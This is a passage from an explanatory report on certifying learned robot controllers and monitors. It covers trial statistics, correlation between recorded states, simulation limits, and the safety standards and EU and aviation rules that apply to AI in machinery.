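The team needs about 300 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.01, the upper limit for SIL 2 in the once-a-year column. To show a rate below 0.001, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 4,700 if one fails.

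Testing 3,000 stops is feasible for a robot arm. A rig that performs one stop a minute would finish in 50 hours, though the team should vary the load, speed and posture to match real use. The hourly limits are much harder to test. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours takes three million hours without one, which is 342 years for a single robot, or 125 days for 1,000 robots running around the clock. A significant update to the learned policy may invalidate the results, and the team would have to start again. A separate stop or backup avoids much of this repetition, because its test results remain useful as long as the new policy does not change the conditions in which the stop or backup has to work.

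The rule requires independent trials, and states from a single recording are not independent. A robot that reaches into a cart passes through many nearly identical states, with the cart in the same place and its feet in the same stance. If the monitor misjudges one of these states, it will probably misjudge the next. Labelling more of them therefore adds little information about other carts and other approaches.

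Statisticians estimate the loss with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if states from the same recording are no more alike than states from different ones, and 1 if they all give the same result. For *k* recordings with *m* states each, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

PRISM's real-robot test used five recordings. The 33 training recordings with even sampling averaged about 207 labelled states each, so suppose the five test recordings contained 200 each. With *ρ* = 0.5, those 1,000 states are worth about ten independent trials. Even a perfect score on ten trials would show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. With *ρ* = 1, the states are worth five trials, and the bound rises to 45%. (The exact formula gives these values, since 3/*n* is too rough for such small numbers.)

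Running more simulations cannot fully replace testing stops on the real robot. If the simulator models the robot's feet incorrectly, 3,000 flawless simulated stops will all share that error. The team still needs real stops to find out how closely the simulator matches the robot.

### What the standards ask of learned components

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The report describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't prove compliance by following it. Heydari Shahna and Mattila used its section on monitoring as the basis for their heavy robot, in which a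 conventional controller takes over from a neural network. They say the design adheres to safety standards "to some extent", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

A successor that does set requirements, TS 22440, is still a draft. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) described it as under development. The page for Part 1 from DIN, the German standards body, titled *Artificial intelligence*, says engineers should use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

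As the hydrogen paper also explains, the scheme classifies AI by six usage levels and three technology classes. The usage levels run from A1, for AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, for AI that cannot affect the safety function because the designers have separated the two well enough. Engineers can use existing methods to develop and review class I AI fully, class II AI partly and class III AI not at all.

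Under this scheme, a learned policy with a conventional stop could qualify for level D if it cannot prevent or delay the stop. According to the paper, designers can use AI at this level because existing risk-reduction measures apply, and they may even update the model while it is in use. A learned monitor that triggers the stop by itself looks much closer to A1. Two robots with the same neural network could therefore need very different assessments, depending on whether the network moves the arm or decides when the arm must stop.

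UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard does not prescribe a halt, a backup or a pass mark. This flexibility suits new technology, but it makes the result depend heavily on how hard the assessor challenges the argument. The standard also calls for developers to keep checking their assumptions in service. For example, a company that argues its stopped cars are safe because help comes within 20 minutes would need to record how long the cars actually wait.

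Carmakers also have ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that they use it alongside ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing is faulty. Engineers assign safety requirements to the AI system and revise them as they learn what it can and cannot do. If a network is unreliable at night, for example, they may have to change the car's safety concept instead of just retraining the network.

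The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 (RISE, *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*). Its current text requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The wording is unclear about whether this includes a network that was trained before sale and no longer changes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, obliges the Commission to add more detailed AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

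The 2026 law also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A learned monitor that stops a robot arm clearly meets the first test. A policy that only moves the arm doesn't meet the first test, but it could meet the second if its failure might hurt someone. A manufacturer could argue that an independent stop makes such a failure harmless, but would need good evidence that the stop works.

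Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the removal of machinery from the AI Act's main regime "concerning", since workers can die if AI that protects them fails. The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without the new AI requirements. But keeping machinery in the main regime would not have closed this gap, because the 2026 law also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028. The greater uncertainty is what the new requirements will contain, as EUROGIP also points out. EUROGIP adds that manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but those standards are late, which was one of the official reasons for the postponement.

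Aviation rules are at an earlier stage. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the plan for this work, which builds on EASA's earlier guidance for machine learning. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA says developers must show that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The evidence includes robustness tests, checks on the training data, monitoring in service and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment.

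EASA's first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for later. A drone controller trained this way would fall outside the first specifications, even if it had a verified backup. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.
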